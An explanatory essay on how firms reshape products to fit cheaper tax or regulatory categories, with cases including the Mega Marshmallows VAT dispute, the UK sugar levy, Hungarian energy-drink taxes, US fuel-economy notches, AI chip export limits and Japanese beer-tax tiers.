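The Court of Appeal sent the Mega Marshmallows case back for a new panel to decide whether people normally eat the marshmallows with their fingers, without deciding that they were confectionery. DuelFuel Nutrition, a food company with a similar dispute, asked the Supreme Court for permission to challenge the ruling. The court refused in July 2025 because it saw no arguable point of law, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and another v DuelFuel Nutrition* (2025).

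The new panel gave its decision in March 2026, in First-tier Tribunal's *Innovative Bites Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). It took "normally" to mean more than half the time, and both sides accepted that there were four ways to eat a Mega Marshmallow:

- **A:** roast it and eat it straight from the skewer
- **B:** roast it, let it cool and take it off with the fingers
- **C:** roast it and put it in a s'more, a sandwich of marshmallow and chocolate between two biscuits
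- **D:** eat it unroasted from the packet with the fingers

B and D plainly involved eating with the fingers, and A did not. HMRC argued that C also did. The panel disagreed, reasoning that someone eating a s'more holds the biscuits and so does not eat the marshmallow with their fingers, just as someone eating a burger does not eat the ketchup with their fingers. The case then depended on whether A + C was greater than B + D.

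Nobody had any figures, so the panel relied on reasoning. It thought A was more common than B because a roasted marshmallow is molten inside and hard to hold. It thought C was more common than D because somebody who wanted a plain snack would probably buy ordinary marshmallows, and the packet mentioned "just snacking" last, after roasting and s'mores. It followed that A + C was greater than B + D, and the company won again.

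The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the ruling about s'mores. If eating a s'more had counted as eating with the fingers, A would have had to exceed B, C and D together, and the panel's findings don't show that it did. The panel also had no evidence of how often people ate marshmallows in each way, so it inferred both comparisons from the product and how shops sold it.

The losing side had 56 days to seek permission to appeal. Tax Adviser said on 20 May 2026 that it was too early to know whether HMRC would do so.

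The deeming rule replaced disputes over what "confectionery" means with disputes over whether people normally eat a food with their fingers. It works well for cereal bars, the product the government wrote it for, because people clearly eat them that way, but it works less well for foods that people eat in several ways.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence does not settle a question, the party with the burden of proof loses, and in tax appeals that is usually the taxpayer. Lord Justice Males remarked in the Court of Appeal that if evidence about eating marshmallows was hard to find, that would be the taxpayer's problem.

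HMRC relied on this in 2026, arguing that the company had to lose because there was no evidence on how often people used each of the four methods. The panel had doubts about placing the burden of proof on the company, because that could mean treating Mega Marshmallows as finger food when no tribunal had found that they were. But it did not need to resolve those doubts, because a court should decide a case on the burden of proof only when it has tried to reach a rational conclusion and cannot.

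HMRC had also chosen not to question the company's witness again. It pointed instead to the witness's statement that freshly roasted marshmallows would burn "fingers". HMRC suggested that people must usually eat them by hand, since the witness had not mentioned burning mouths, but the panel was not persuaded.

The burden of proof therefore protects HMRC less than it first appears to. A seller can usually find out how customers use a product more easily than HMRC can, and a strict burden gives the seller a reason to do so. But if a tribunal is willing to draw inferences from little evidence, the seller may do better by not investigating.

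Tribunals often describe their standard as the view of an ordinary person, by which they mean one who knows everything the tribunal has heard. Jacob simplified this to a reasonable view of all the facts. The standard therefore isn't the view of a shopper who doesn't know how much potato is in a Pringle, and in practice it is the panel's own judgment.

That judgment is hard to overturn, because a higher court will interfere on such a question only if the panel misread the law or reached a conclusion that no reasonable tribunal could have reached. Two panels could therefore weigh the same features differently and both decisions would stand. A panel also does not have to follow another of the same rank, so the Pringles tribunal was free to depart from the Dippers decision.

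### Evidence that the seller controls

Until March 2017, the front of a packet of Mega Marshmallows showed a marshmallow over a fire, a s'more and a bitten marshmallow. From March 2019 these pictures appeared only on the back, and the front showed a marshmallow on a stick with the words "Toast Me !!". Neither panel of the First-tier Tribunal suggested that tax was the reason for the change. But both panels relied on the packaging and on where supermarkets placed the product, and a seller who knows this can design the packaging and try to influence the placement.

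Innovative Bites also charges VAT at the standard rate on mini marshmallows it presents as snacks and at the zero rate on those it presents as a baking product, such as for decorating cakes. If the marshmallows are essentially the same, this is close to relabelling, although it is lawful if the presentation truthfully reflects how people use them.

Presentation does not always decide a food's category. Jaffa Cakes kept their zero rate despite being packaged and shelved like biscuits. Warren thought that packaging and marketing matter only for what they reveal about the food, which would make a misleading packet weak evidence. This view is harder to apply to a food such as a marshmallow, whose category depends largely on what people buy it for. The packet is then some of the best evidence available, and it can also change how people use the food.

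### Years of delay

The Mega Marshmallows case had taken more than six and a half years and four hearings by March 2026. A dispute over Marks & Spencer's chocolate teacakes, which were eventually classed as cakes, ran for more than ten years, according to *Are Pringles crisps?* by the law firm CMS. In 2014, the snowball makers were challenging a 1995 ruling by the tax authority.

Who bears the risk during those years depends on whether the seller charges VAT. Procter & Gamble went on charging VAT on Pringles, as O'Reilly noted, so it owed no back tax when it lost. Innovative Bites had treated its marshmallows as zero-rated, so if it had lost, it would have owed nearly half a million pounds that it had not added to its prices. A cautious firm may therefore pay the higher rate on a product that qualifies for the lower one, while a competitor willing to take the risk can charge less for years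 and may turn out to have applied the correct rate.

### The case for vague tests

HMRC acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition of a cake or a biscuit, but it regards the distinction as "usually clear in practice". A Victoria sponge, for example, is obviously a cake. Exact definitions covering every food would need constant revision as new foods appeared.

A multi-factor test can cover some of those new foods without a change in the law. The supermarket Morrisons argued that certain fruit and oat bars were not confectionery, and a panel rejected its appeal. In 2023 the Upper Tribunal ordered a new hearing because the panel should have considered that the bars were healthy and that Morrisons marketed them that way. The First-tier Tribunal, which reheard the case, recorded that the panel should also have considered that the bars lacked the cane sugar, butter or flour of traditional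 confectionery. The existing test could cover the bars, but Morrisons had to go through a second hearing to get an answer.

Vague wording is also harder to design around than a numerical threshold. Suppose Parliament had taxed only snacks with at least 40% potato. Procter & Gamble could have avoided the tax by cutting the potato in Pringles from 42% to 39.9%, a change few customers would have noticed. The model of Gillitzer and colleagues predicts this kind of crowding just below a line. Under the wording "made from the potato", the same cut would not have helped. Walkers failed to escape the tax with a product that was 39–40% potato. The drawback of vague wording is that an honest maker cannot work out its tax from its recipe.

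The wording of the law also limits this flexibility. Doritos contain no potato, so no weighing of factors could bring them within an exception for potato products, and only Parliament could do so by changing the law.

Reported cases make the categories look more uncertain than they are, because hard cases are more likely to reach court. The two sides have little reason to litigate if the answer is obvious or the tax at stake is less than the lawyers' fees. The law reports also leave out firms that gave in to HMRC and products that manufacturers designed to avoid a dispute, as CMS thinks some snack makers might. Some reported cases, such as the one over Chocolate Dundees, were not close, however. The cases can't be used to estimate what share of food sales is in dispute or how much revenue the disputes cost.

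## Changing a measured quantity to cross a threshold

A laboratory can tell whether a drink contains 4.9g or 5g of sugar per 100 millilitres, so a tax threshold at 5g leaves the maker little to dispute. The maker can still change the recipe to get below the threshold. Whether that defeats the tax depends on how closely the measured quantity tracks the harm and how much of that quantity the maker has to remove.

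### Britain's levy on sugary drinks

George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016, and it took effect in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers owe nothing on drinks with less than 5g of sugar per 100ml. They originally paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5g but less than 8g, and 24p on those with 8g or more. The rates have since risen to 19.4p and 25.9p, according to Food Ingredients First.

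The levy covers packaged drinks with added sugar. It exempts pure fruit juice and drinks that are at least 75% milk or milk substitute. It also exempts drinks with more than 1.2% alcohol, alcohol-free versions of alcoholic drinks, and firms that sell less than a million litres a year in Britain.

At the original rates, a maker that cut a drink's sugar from 5g to 4.9g per 100ml removed one gram of sugar from each litre and saved 18p in tax. The same cut at the 8g threshold saved only 6p, so makers had a much stronger reason to get below 5g.

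### How far the recipes moved

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, collected 209,637 observations of drinks from three supermarkets' websites between September 2015 and February 2019. They extended the trend from before the announcement and compared that projection with what happened. They did the same for exempt juices and milk drinks, which the levy should not have affected.

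| Share of drinks above 5g | Before the announcement | February 2019 | Gap from the projected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible drinks | 51.7% | 15.4% | −33.8 points |
| Branded eligible drinks | 57.9% | 17.6% | −43.5 points |
| Exempt drinks | 68.1% | about 65% | −7.9 points |

Fifty days after the announcement, the share of eligible drinks above 5g was still on its old trend. It was 19.5 percentage points below that trend fifty days before the levy began, and 30.7 points below fifty days after it began. Supermarkets' own-brand drinks changed less because they started with less sugar and supermarkets were already cutting it.

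Exempt drinks also ended up 7.9 points below their trend, though Scarborough and colleagues see little evidence that the levy affected them. Even if a general move away from sugar caused that entire gap and an equal change in eligible drinks, the levy could still account for about 26 points of the change in eligible drinks.

After the levy began, Scarborough and colleagues saw a peak in drinks with between 4.5g and 5g of sugar, the bunching that theory predicts. The UK government later estimated in *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) that drinks with 4.5g to 4.9g make up 11% of soft drink sales. This is only a rough guide to the size of the peak, because some of those drinks would have been there without the levy.

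The cuts were mostly large. According to the study, the levy reduced the sugar in eligible drinks by an average of 2.13g per 100ml, or 38% of its late 2015 level. About a third of the drinks crossed the 5g line because of the levy. If the rest had stayed the same, the drinks that crossed would have lost an average of about 6g per 100ml. This figure is rough because some drinks will have lost sugar without crossing the line, and some makers replaced a product instead of changing its recipe.

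These results weight every drink equally, however well it sells. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* (Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues, 2020) matched recipes to sales for 195 brands. The government response cites a 30% fall in the total sugar sold in soft drinks between 2015 and 2018, and a fall in average sugar content from 4.4g to 2.9g per 100ml. These falls aren't measured against a projected trend, so they include changes that would have happened anyway.

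*Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* used purchase records from about 22,000 households a week. A year after the levy began, households were buying 85.8% less of the drinks in the lower tax tier than the earlier trend implied, and 37.8% less of those in the higher tier. They were buying slightly more soft drinks in total. Drinks just above the tax threshold nearly disappeared while many sweeter ones survived, which fits the model of Gillitzer and colleagues.

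Manufacturers did not return to their old recipes once attention faded. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* followed one supermarket until March 2020 and found that the share of eligible drinks with less than 5g of sugar per 100ml was still rising slowly.

### Avoidance that the government wanted

The levy raised £240 million in its first year, against an original forecast of £520 million. This shortfall was consistent with the levy's purpose, though it would be a failure for most taxes. The government had given makers two years' notice so that they could change their products, and they could only get a drink under the threshold by taking out sugar, which contributes to tooth decay and weight gain. The official response cites a 12% relative fall in children's hospital admissions to have decayed teeth removed.

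Price changes seem to have had less effect. Scarborough and colleagues found that prices in the higher tier rose by only 7.5p a litre, under a third of the levy, while drinks in the lower tier became cheaper. Prices would have given shoppers only a weak signal of which drinks the government was taxing.

A maker just under the threshold still has no reason to cut sugar further, as ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out in *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). A maker at 12g has no reason to cut to 9g either, since the tax is the same. About two-thirds of the exempt drinks had at least 5g of sugar in February 2019, and sugar in a milkshake isn't obviously less harmful than sugar in lemonade.

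### Moving the line to 4.5g

The UK government consulted from April to July 2025 on lowering the threshold to 4g. Producers replied that most drinks between 4g and 5g were already as low as technically possible, and trade bodies complained that the government was changing the target. On 25 November 2025 the government settled on 4.5g, effective from 1 January 2028, nine months later than first proposed.

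A drink with 4.9g will have to lose about a tenth of its sugar to reach 4.4g. The government assumes that makers of 65% of the newly taxed sales will do this, because it calculates that 65% of drinks above the line dropped below it the first time. (The share of drinks above the line actually fell from 51.7% to 15.4%, a drop of about 70%, but the official figure measures the drop against the projected trend.) I would treat the 65% as a guess. The required cut is smaller this time, but many of these drinks have already been reformulated once, and their makers may have no changes left that customers won't notice.

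The exemption for milk drinks with added sugar will end on the same date. Makers will be able to deduct the lactose that occurs naturally in milk, including milk powder, but not lactose added as an ingredient, lactose from whey powder, or lactose already broken down into simpler sugars. The government followed health experts' advice on this, but the rule also stops makers from sweetening a milkshake with lactose and then deducting it. Soya and oat drinks will be taxable if they have added sugar and reach 4.5g. Milkshakes that cafés make to order will stay outside the levy.

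The government promised to make no more changes to the levy in the current Parliament. A firm that has just paid to get under 5g has reason to want that promise, because it may otherwise expect the threshold to fall after every successful reformulation. But the review began with the *Soft Drinks Industry Levy review* (2024), published by the Starmer government, and that government ended in 2026. The changes also needed legislation after they were announced, so firms had to start preparing for the 2028 plan before it was certain.

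### Energy drinks in Hungary

In September 2011 Hungary began taxing packaged foods and drinks according to ingredients it considered unhealthy. WHO's *Using price policies to promote healthier diets* gives the rules for energy drinks as of January 2012. Hungary charged 250 forints a litre (about €0.80) on drinks with more than 100mg of taurine or more than 1mg per 100ml of methylxanthines, the family of stimulants that includes caffeine.

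Makers had already started looking for other ingredients. In October 2011 Hell Energy released a version of its drink with natural ingredients instead of caffeine, according to Trade Magazin's *Forced price increase may end the energy drink boom*. The government objected to manufacturers' "tricks". Hell replied that it had begun developing the drink a year earlier.

WHO also reports that manufacturers continually reformulated their products, particularly energy drinks, to avoid the tax. It lists the use of "non-taxed but similarly unhealthy ingredients" among the unintended consequences, but does not name the ingredients, so the scale of the substitution is unclear.

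Hungary's parliament changed the tax's definition of energy drinks in November 2011 and again in January 2013, according to *The Hungarian Public Health Product Tax* (2019), a presentation by the country's National Institute of Pharmacy and Nutrition. The second amendment introduced a much lower rate, 40 forints a litre, for drinks with more than 15mg per 100ml of methylxanthines such as caffeine. Trade Magazin reported in *Energy drinks slowly leave the tutti-frutti flavour behind* that the Austrian maker of Bomba then cut the drink's caffeine to below 15mg and took the words "energy drink" off the can.

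By 2024 the top rate of 390 forints a litre applied to drinks that combined methylxanthines with taurine, ginseng or the amino acid L-arginine, according to *Annex Public Health Product Charge* (2024), a guide from the online marketplace eMAG. A briefing for Hungarian members of parliament by Képviselői Információs Szolgálat (2024) lists the same ingredients. The longer list suggests that lawmakers were adding ingredients in response to changes in manufacturers' recipes.

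The tax partly worked. WHO's *Public Health Product Tax in Hungary* reports that parliament amended it five times to close loopholes after makers had made "superficial modifications" to recipes. But it also reports that about 40% of makers of unhealthy foods changed their products, 28% by reducing an unhealthy ingredient and 12% by removing it. *Assessment of the Impact of a Public Health Product Tax* (Martos, Bakacs and colleagues, 2015) found that the share of adults who consumed energy drinks fell from 22% in 2012 to 16% in 2014. The survey relied on self-reports, however, and respondents may not have counted drinks that were no longer labelled "energy drink".

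The British levy is harder to avoid by substitution because it applies to total sugar, so replacing one sugar with another doesn't lower the tax. A maker can switch to artificial sweeteners, which worried some public respondents to the consultation, but this still removes the sugar. Hungary named particular stimulants, so a maker could look for unlisted ones.

### A tenth of a mile per gallon

The American Gas Guzzler Tax, which manufacturers pay on new cars with poor fuel economy, is also based on something close to the harm, since a car that uses more petrol pollutes more. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) gives the example of a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon, which owes $4,500. At 14.4 it owes $5,400, so a drop of a tenth of a mile per gallon adds $900 to the tax.

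The full schedule has eleven such jumps. The tax is zero on a car rated at 22.5, $1,000 on one rated just below that, and $7,700 on the lowest-rated cars. The rating comes from tests in which the manufacturer runs the car on rollers through simulated city and highway courses. In 2008 the tax applied to 77 of 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission, mostly in expensive performance cars, and raised about $172 million.

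Sallee and Slemrod found significantly more cars just on the cheaper side of the notches than a smooth distribution would produce. Models that sold well were more likely to be there, which makes sense if much of the cost of redesigning a car is fixed, because the tax saving grows with every sale.

Canada provided a cleaner test because its scheme apparently surprised carmakers. In March 2007 the government introduced taxes and rebates that also had notches. Manufacturers had already designed and tested their 2007 models, but they could still change their 2008 and 2009 models. They modified cars that were close to a notch, which is hard to explain except as a response to the new scheme.

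Carmakers also respond to notches that involve no tax. American showroom labels give fuel economy in whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.49 miles per gallon on the highway is labelled 29 and one with 29.50 is labelled 30. Sallee and Slemrod found manipulation at these cutoffs too, presumably because buyers care about the number on the label. Among the tax notches, they found more manipulation where the jump in tax was larger.

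They concluded that the net effect of these small adjustments on welfare was negative. A calculation shows how that can happen. Over 150,000 miles, a car that gets 14.5 miles per gallon uses about 72 gallons less than one that gets 14.4. If that improvement saves $900 in tax, a manufacturer would spend up to $12.50 for each gallon saved. Improving a car from 13.5 to 14.4 would save about 690 gallons but no tax, because both ratings fall in the same band.

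So the number and position of the thresholds matter even when the measure is close to the harm. Britain's drinks makers had to remove a lot of sugar to escape the levy, because there were few thresholds and most drinks started well above them. A carmaker near one of eleven closely spaced notches can get the full reward for a trivial improvement. Some drinks makers must have done the same by cutting sugar from 5.1g to 4.9g, but they don't seem to have been typical.

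The Gas Guzzler Tax has always exempted light trucks, which include pickups, vans and sport-utility vehicles. Congress originally wanted to spare vehicles used on farms and by businesses, but a manufacturer can also sell a family sport-utility vehicle with very poor fuel economy and owe nothing. Canada's 2007 tax, by contrast, exempted pickups but covered vans and sport-utility vehicles.

### Chips designed for export limits

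American export controls on AI chips show how an AI company responds to a numerical threshold, although they are not a tax. The incentive to stay below the threshold is stronger than under most taxes, because a company that cannot get a licence for a chip above it cannot legally sell that chip to China at any price.

The first major US export controls on these chips, in October 2022, restricted those that reached thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data with one another. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia kept the A100's computing performance, cut its data exchange to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China as the A800. It made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800. The slower connections made it harder to train large models, which requires many chips to work together,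 but did not prevent it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year after the first controls, the US government tightened them to stop companies from selling chips designed to fall just under the limits, according to the Romanian news report *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. The new rule replaced the data exchange test with tests of total computing performance and performance per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

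Nvidia then produced the H20, which *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes as specially designed to meet the American limits. It had far less computing performance than the H100 but more and faster memory, which is valuable for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence for it and for other chips that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume.

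Nvidia reduced its chips' data-exchange speed when the rule measured that, and their computing performance when the rule changed. Both times it kept abilities that the current rule did not restrict, much as Hungarian drinks makers kept looking for unlisted ingredients. The comparison isn't exact, because the H20 was much worse for training, so the new rule achieved part of its purpose.

The US government then moved away from a fixed cut-off. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The next month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such exports with case-by-case review (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Among other conditions, an outside laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half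 of what the company shipped to American customers. Eligible H200s that entered the US on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Licences for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips followed between December 2025 and May 2026. But the Chinese government also restricted imports, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese licences only in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

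A limit on chip exports also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. Data centres in places such as Singapore had expanded and were renting computing power to Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026 the US government extended its licence requirement to five more countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and restricted sales to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. To apply that restriction, officials need to know who will use a chip, which they cannot learn by measuring the chip.

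## Making products that fit a cheaper category of alcohol

Japanese brewers could reduce their beer tax more easily than British soft-drink makers, who had to remove sugar to escape the levy. For decades, Japan's tax rate on a beer-like drink depended mainly on its malt content, so a brewer could take out the malt, leave in the alcohol, and owe less than half as much.

### Duty by type of drink

Governments can tax alcohol by a drink's pure alcohol content, volume or price. Many choose a rate, and sometimes a method, for each type of drink, such as beer, wine or spirits. Two drinks of the same strength can then carry different duties because only one is legally beer. Vital Strategies' *Principles of Alcohol Taxation*, a public health guide, recommends starting instead with the same tax on each litre of pure alcohol, whatever the type of drink.

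These tax differences often have historical causes. *Addiction and Alcohol Tax*, a preliminary draft by Hayashida, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), traces Japan's high beer tax to beer's former status as a luxury and to a wish to protect sake breweries. The draft also compares leading products, using household purchase records from 2014 to early 2021. In the table below, happoshu is low-malt beer, and third-category beer usually has no malt.

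| | Average strength | Average price of a can | Tax on a 350ml can until September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 5.2% | ¥201 | ¥77 |
| Happoshu | 5.1% | ¥132 | ¥46.99 |
| Third-category beer | 5.6% | ¥108 | ¥28 |
| Canned cocktails and similar | 7.4% | ¥118 | ¥28 |

On these averages, the tax per millilitre of alcohol was about three times as high for beer as for third-category beer, and about four times as high as for a canned cocktail. Someone who switched from beer to third-category beer saved ¥49 of tax per can and drank slightly more alcohol. If the duty was meant to discourage drinking, its categories undermined that purpose.

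### Less and less malt

Japan's Liquor Tax Act used to define beer as having a malt content of at least 67%. In 1994 the brewer Suntory launched Hops, a drink with 65% malt, according to Tokyo Weekender's *Why Beer Is Cheaper in Japan Now, and Its Budget Rivals Aren't*. Hops was legally happoshu, which was taxed at a lower rate, and other brewers soon copied it. In 1996 the Ministry of Finance extended the beer rate to happoshu with more than 50% malt. The brewers responded with happoshu containing less than 25% malt, according to *Japanese Drinkers Stick Near to Beer*.

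The government tried again in 2003, raising the tax on happoshu with under 25% malt from ¥105,000 to ¥134,250 a kilolitre, or from ¥36.75 to ¥46.99 a can, according to a notice from Japan's National Tax Agency. The same reform widened the happoshu category to include sparkling drinks made with unmalted barley or wheat, so brewers could not avoid the happoshu tax simply by leaving the grain unmalted. In 2004 Sapporo launched a beer-like drink made without malt. Such drinks used protein from soya or peas instead, and the public came to call them "third beer".

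The 2003 tax increase on happoshu probably encouraged this. Before it, moving from low-malt happoshu to the category that third beer later used would have saved about ¥12.50 a can in tax. Afterwards, the saving was nearly ¥23.

In May 2006 the government raised the tax on third-category beer by ¥3.80 a can and cut the tax on beer by ¥0.70. *Nested Logit Demand Estimation in Japanese Beer-like Beverage Markets* (Kusuda, 2016) estimates demand for 21 brands from shop sales in the summer and autumn of 2005 and 2006. After the change, a rise in the price of beer or happoshu sent fewer buyers to third-category beer than before. Kusuda takes this as a sign that third-category beer had become less attractive on price. However, the study has no comparison group of drinks unaffected by the reform, so something else may have changed buyers' behaviour between the two years.

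The legal definition also became very specific. Under the version that applied until September 2026, set out in Japan's National Tax Agency's *酒税率一覧表*, brewers could make a third-category beer in two ways. One was to ferment sugar, hops and water with one of three listed sets of ingredients. The first set was pea protein and caramel, with or without dietary fibre, the second was based on soya protein, and the third included maize and tripotassium citrate. The other way was to add spirits made from barley or wheat to happoshu with less than 50% malt. These look like the recipes of particular products. Writing recipes into law makes it harder to invent a new drink that qualifies, but it also ties the lower rate to what brewers were making when officials drew up the list.

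### One rate from October 2026

Japan's Ministry of Finance eventually said that tax gaps between similar drinks were affecting product development and sales, and set out a revenue-neutral plan to bring the rates together in three steps. The reform, adopted in 2017, also lowered the malt requirement for beer to 50% and allowed brewers to add fruit and spices.

| Tax on a 350ml can | Beer | Happoshu, under 25% malt | Third-category beer |
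|---|---|---|---|
| Just before May 2006 | ¥77.70 | ¥46.99 | ¥24.20 |
| From May 2006 | ¥77 | ¥46.99 | ¥28 |
| From October 2020 | ¥70 | ¥46.99 | ¥37.80 |
| From October 2023 | ¥63.35 | ¥46.99 | ¥46.99 |
| From October 2026 | ¥54.25 | ¥54.25 | ¥54.25 |

The last step took effect on 1 October 2026, as Tokyo Weekender confirms. Brewers had already begun adding more malt. Suntory did so with Kinmugi, a leading third-category brand, to sell it as beer. Asahi, Kirin and Sapporo also turned third-category brands into beer, according to Jiji Press' *ビール競争激化へ備え*. This is strong evidence that the tax greatly influenced the old recipes, since brewers changed them as the tax reason for them disappeared.

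The effect on buyers is clearest for the first step, in October 2020. Hayashida and colleagues found that brewers and shops passed on the tax changes almost in full. Third-category beer's share of household purchases rose as people stocked up just before its tax increased, then fell well below its earlier level. Beer's share did the reverse. Over the whole period, third-category beer made up about half of purchases in the sample and beer about a fifth, but the sample covers only major products bought by households and includes canned cocktails and alcohol-free beer.

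Figures from the four largest brewers, compiled on a different basis, show a similar pattern. Beer made up 57.8% of their beer-type sales in the first half of 2026, up 2.1 percentage points, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Jan.-June Beer, Quasi-Beer Sales Down for 4th Year in Row* (2026). *Tax Cut Boosts Beer Sales in Japan by 20 Pct in Oct* (2026) reports that beer sales rose 20% in October, the first month of the single rate.

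That 20% is probably a poor guide to the lasting effect. Some drinkers will have waited for the tax cut, as they did in 2020, and brands such as Kinmugi may now count as beer. If the comparison is with October 2025, the baseline may also be low, because a system failure that September temporarily and sharply reduced Asahi's sales.

Reclassifying drinks can also distort official revenue figures. Since October 2023, Japan has counted sparkling drinks as happoshu if they contain hops or certain bittering agents, or if they resemble beer in flavour, colour and other properties. In one annual comparison, Japan's National Tax Agency reported that revenue from happoshu rose by 55.9% and revenue from liqueurs fell by 48.2%. Third-category beers made with spirits used to count as liqueurs, so much of this shift probably came from the same drinks being counted in a different category.

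So far, the evidence on what brewers will do next is only trade commentary. An analyst at Fitch Solutions predicted in BeverageDaily's *Japan beer tax cheer?* (2021) that they would stop concentrating on low-tax products and innovate in every category. But they still have a tax reason to favour chu-hi, a sparkling mixed drink usually based on spirits. The tax on a can is only ¥35 under the new rates, and at 9% alcohol that is a little over a third as much tax per millilitre of alcohol as on a 5% beer. The resemblance rule should stop brewers from claiming the chu-hi rate for a beer without hops, but only if officials can agree on what resembles beer.

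### The dispute over Goku Zero

Sapporo launched Goku Zero in June 2013 as a third-category beer with no sugars and no purines (compounds associated with gout). It sold the equivalent of 200 million cans by the end of April 2014, according to The Japan Times (2014). The Act taxed third-category beer at ¥80,000 a kilolitre and sparkling drinks at a basic rate of ¥220,000, a difference of ¥49 a can.

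In January 2014 the National Tax Agency asked how Sapporo made the drink. Sapporo could not persuade the agency that the drink qualified, so it stopped selling it, changed the production method and relaunched it as happoshu on 15 July. It also amended its tax returns and paid about ¥11.6 billion, including a late-payment charge. That was more than twice the ¥5 billion profit its parent company had forecast for the year. Kyodo's *Sapporo Breweries Pays Retroactive Taxes* reported that Sapporo paid to limit any further cost while it was still examining the data the agency had asked for.

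Sapporo later concluded that the original drink had been third-category beer after all and asked for ¥11.5 billion back. Tax offices refused in April 2015, and the company sued in April 2017.

The case depended on when the ingredients went into the tank. Sapporo had made a base happoshu and then added spirits, which was permitted. But a regulation required the base to be "fermented" with malt and hops among its ingredients. Sapporo argued that the base qualified as long as the ingredients had gone in before fermentation ended. The Tokyo District Court held in February 2019 that fermentation had to take place after the last ingredient went in, and found no evidence that it had.

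Sapporo appealed and lost again in Tokyo High Court's *更正すべき理由がない旨の通知処分取消請求控訴事件* (2020). The High Court relied on a deeming rule in the Liquor Tax Act, under which mixing anything except water into a finished liquor generally counts as making a new liquor. Adding an ingredient to a fermented base could therefore produce a new drink that had not itself fermented. Sapporo also said a tax official had once given an answer supporting its reading, but the court found that the memo of the conversation did not show this. The Supreme Court dismissed the company's petition on 15 December 2020, as Sapporo Holdings' *Notice Concerning Decision of Supreme Court* (2020) records, nearly seven years after the first query.

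In 西山 (2019), *「第三のビール」をめぐる課税訴訟*, the law professor Yumi Nishiyama criticised the District Court's reasoning. The regulation does not specify whether ingredients must be added before or during fermentation, and the deeming rule comes from a different part of the Act. If a brewer needs that rule to work out which rate applies, the law may violate the principle that taxpayers should be able to see clearly what makes them liable. This criticism seems fair because, although the court's reading is possible, a careful brewer could have read the regulation the other way.

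The tax office could also observe less in Sapporo's case than in the British food disputes. A tribunal can look at a Jaffa Cake and eat it, but Goku Zero's category depended on the order of steps in the brewery, which tasting could not reveal, and Sapporo held the records. The courts let the company keep its recipe secret, so the published judgments omit details, and other brewers who read the rule still cannot tell exactly which process failed to meet it.

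### Australia and Britain

In April 2008 the Australian government raised the excise on ready-mixed drinks made with spirits, often called alcopops, from A$39.36 to A$66.67 per litre of pure alcohol. Ministers said they wanted to reduce binge drinking among young people. The excise on a 375ml can at 5% alcohol rose from about 74 cents to A$1.25. The excise on a malt-based drink of the same size and strength was about 57 cents, because the drink counted as beer and the first 1.15 percentage points of alcohol in beer were exempt.

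Drinks companies responded to the tax rise on spirit-based mixes by making sweet malt-based drinks that tasted much like a vodka mixer. Wine was another way to avoid the higher tax, since Australia taxed it on its wholesale value. In 2009 Parliament narrowed the definition of beer by requiring a minimum bitterness and limiting sugar, which real beers could meet easily and the imitations could not. Sales of spirit-based mixes fell sharply after the tax rise, but sales of bottled spirits went up, so some drinkers were evidently mixing their own. The new malt-based drinks show that companies looked for a cheaper category, but not how much of the lost trade they captured.

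Britain had wide gaps between types of drink until August 2023, when it moved to duty by strength. Just before the change, a litre at 5% alcohol owed:

| Type of drink | Duty per litre |
|---|---|
| Still cider | 40p |
| Beer | 95p |
| Wine or made-wine | £1.26 |
| Spirits with a mixer | £1.44 |

Made-wine was a residual category for fermented drinks, such as mead, that were not grape wine, beer or cider. It also included cider with added fruit flavours, so adding strawberry to a 5% cider more than tripled the duty.

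Cider duty also depended on volume within broad bands of strength. The duty on a litre of still cider was 40p at both 5% and 6.8%, while beer duty rose with strength. At 7.4%, the duty was 51p on a litre of cider and £1.41 on a litre of beer. This favoured cheap, strong cider, some of it made with little apple juice. In 2010 the government required cider to contain at least 35% juice, but it kept the low rate for cider that met this requirement.

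### Challenges from higher-taxed rivals

A firm in the more expensive category can also challenge the boundary between categories. In 1995 the European Communities, Canada and the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Japan's low tax on shochu, a Japanese spirit. Japan charged ¥155,700 a kilolitre on the main type of shochu at 25% alcohol, and ¥982,300 on whisky at 40%. Per degree of alcohol, the tax on whisky was about four times as high.

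Japan replied that the rates did not depend on where a drink came from, since foreign shochu paid the low rate too. But WTO rules forbid any extra tax on an imported product that is "like" a domestic one. They also forbid a more than trivial tax difference between imported and domestic products that compete directly, if it protects domestic producers. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), the WTO's Appellate Body upheld findings that Japan had broken both rules, because vodka was like shochu and whisky, brandy, rum, gin and liqueurs competed directly with it.

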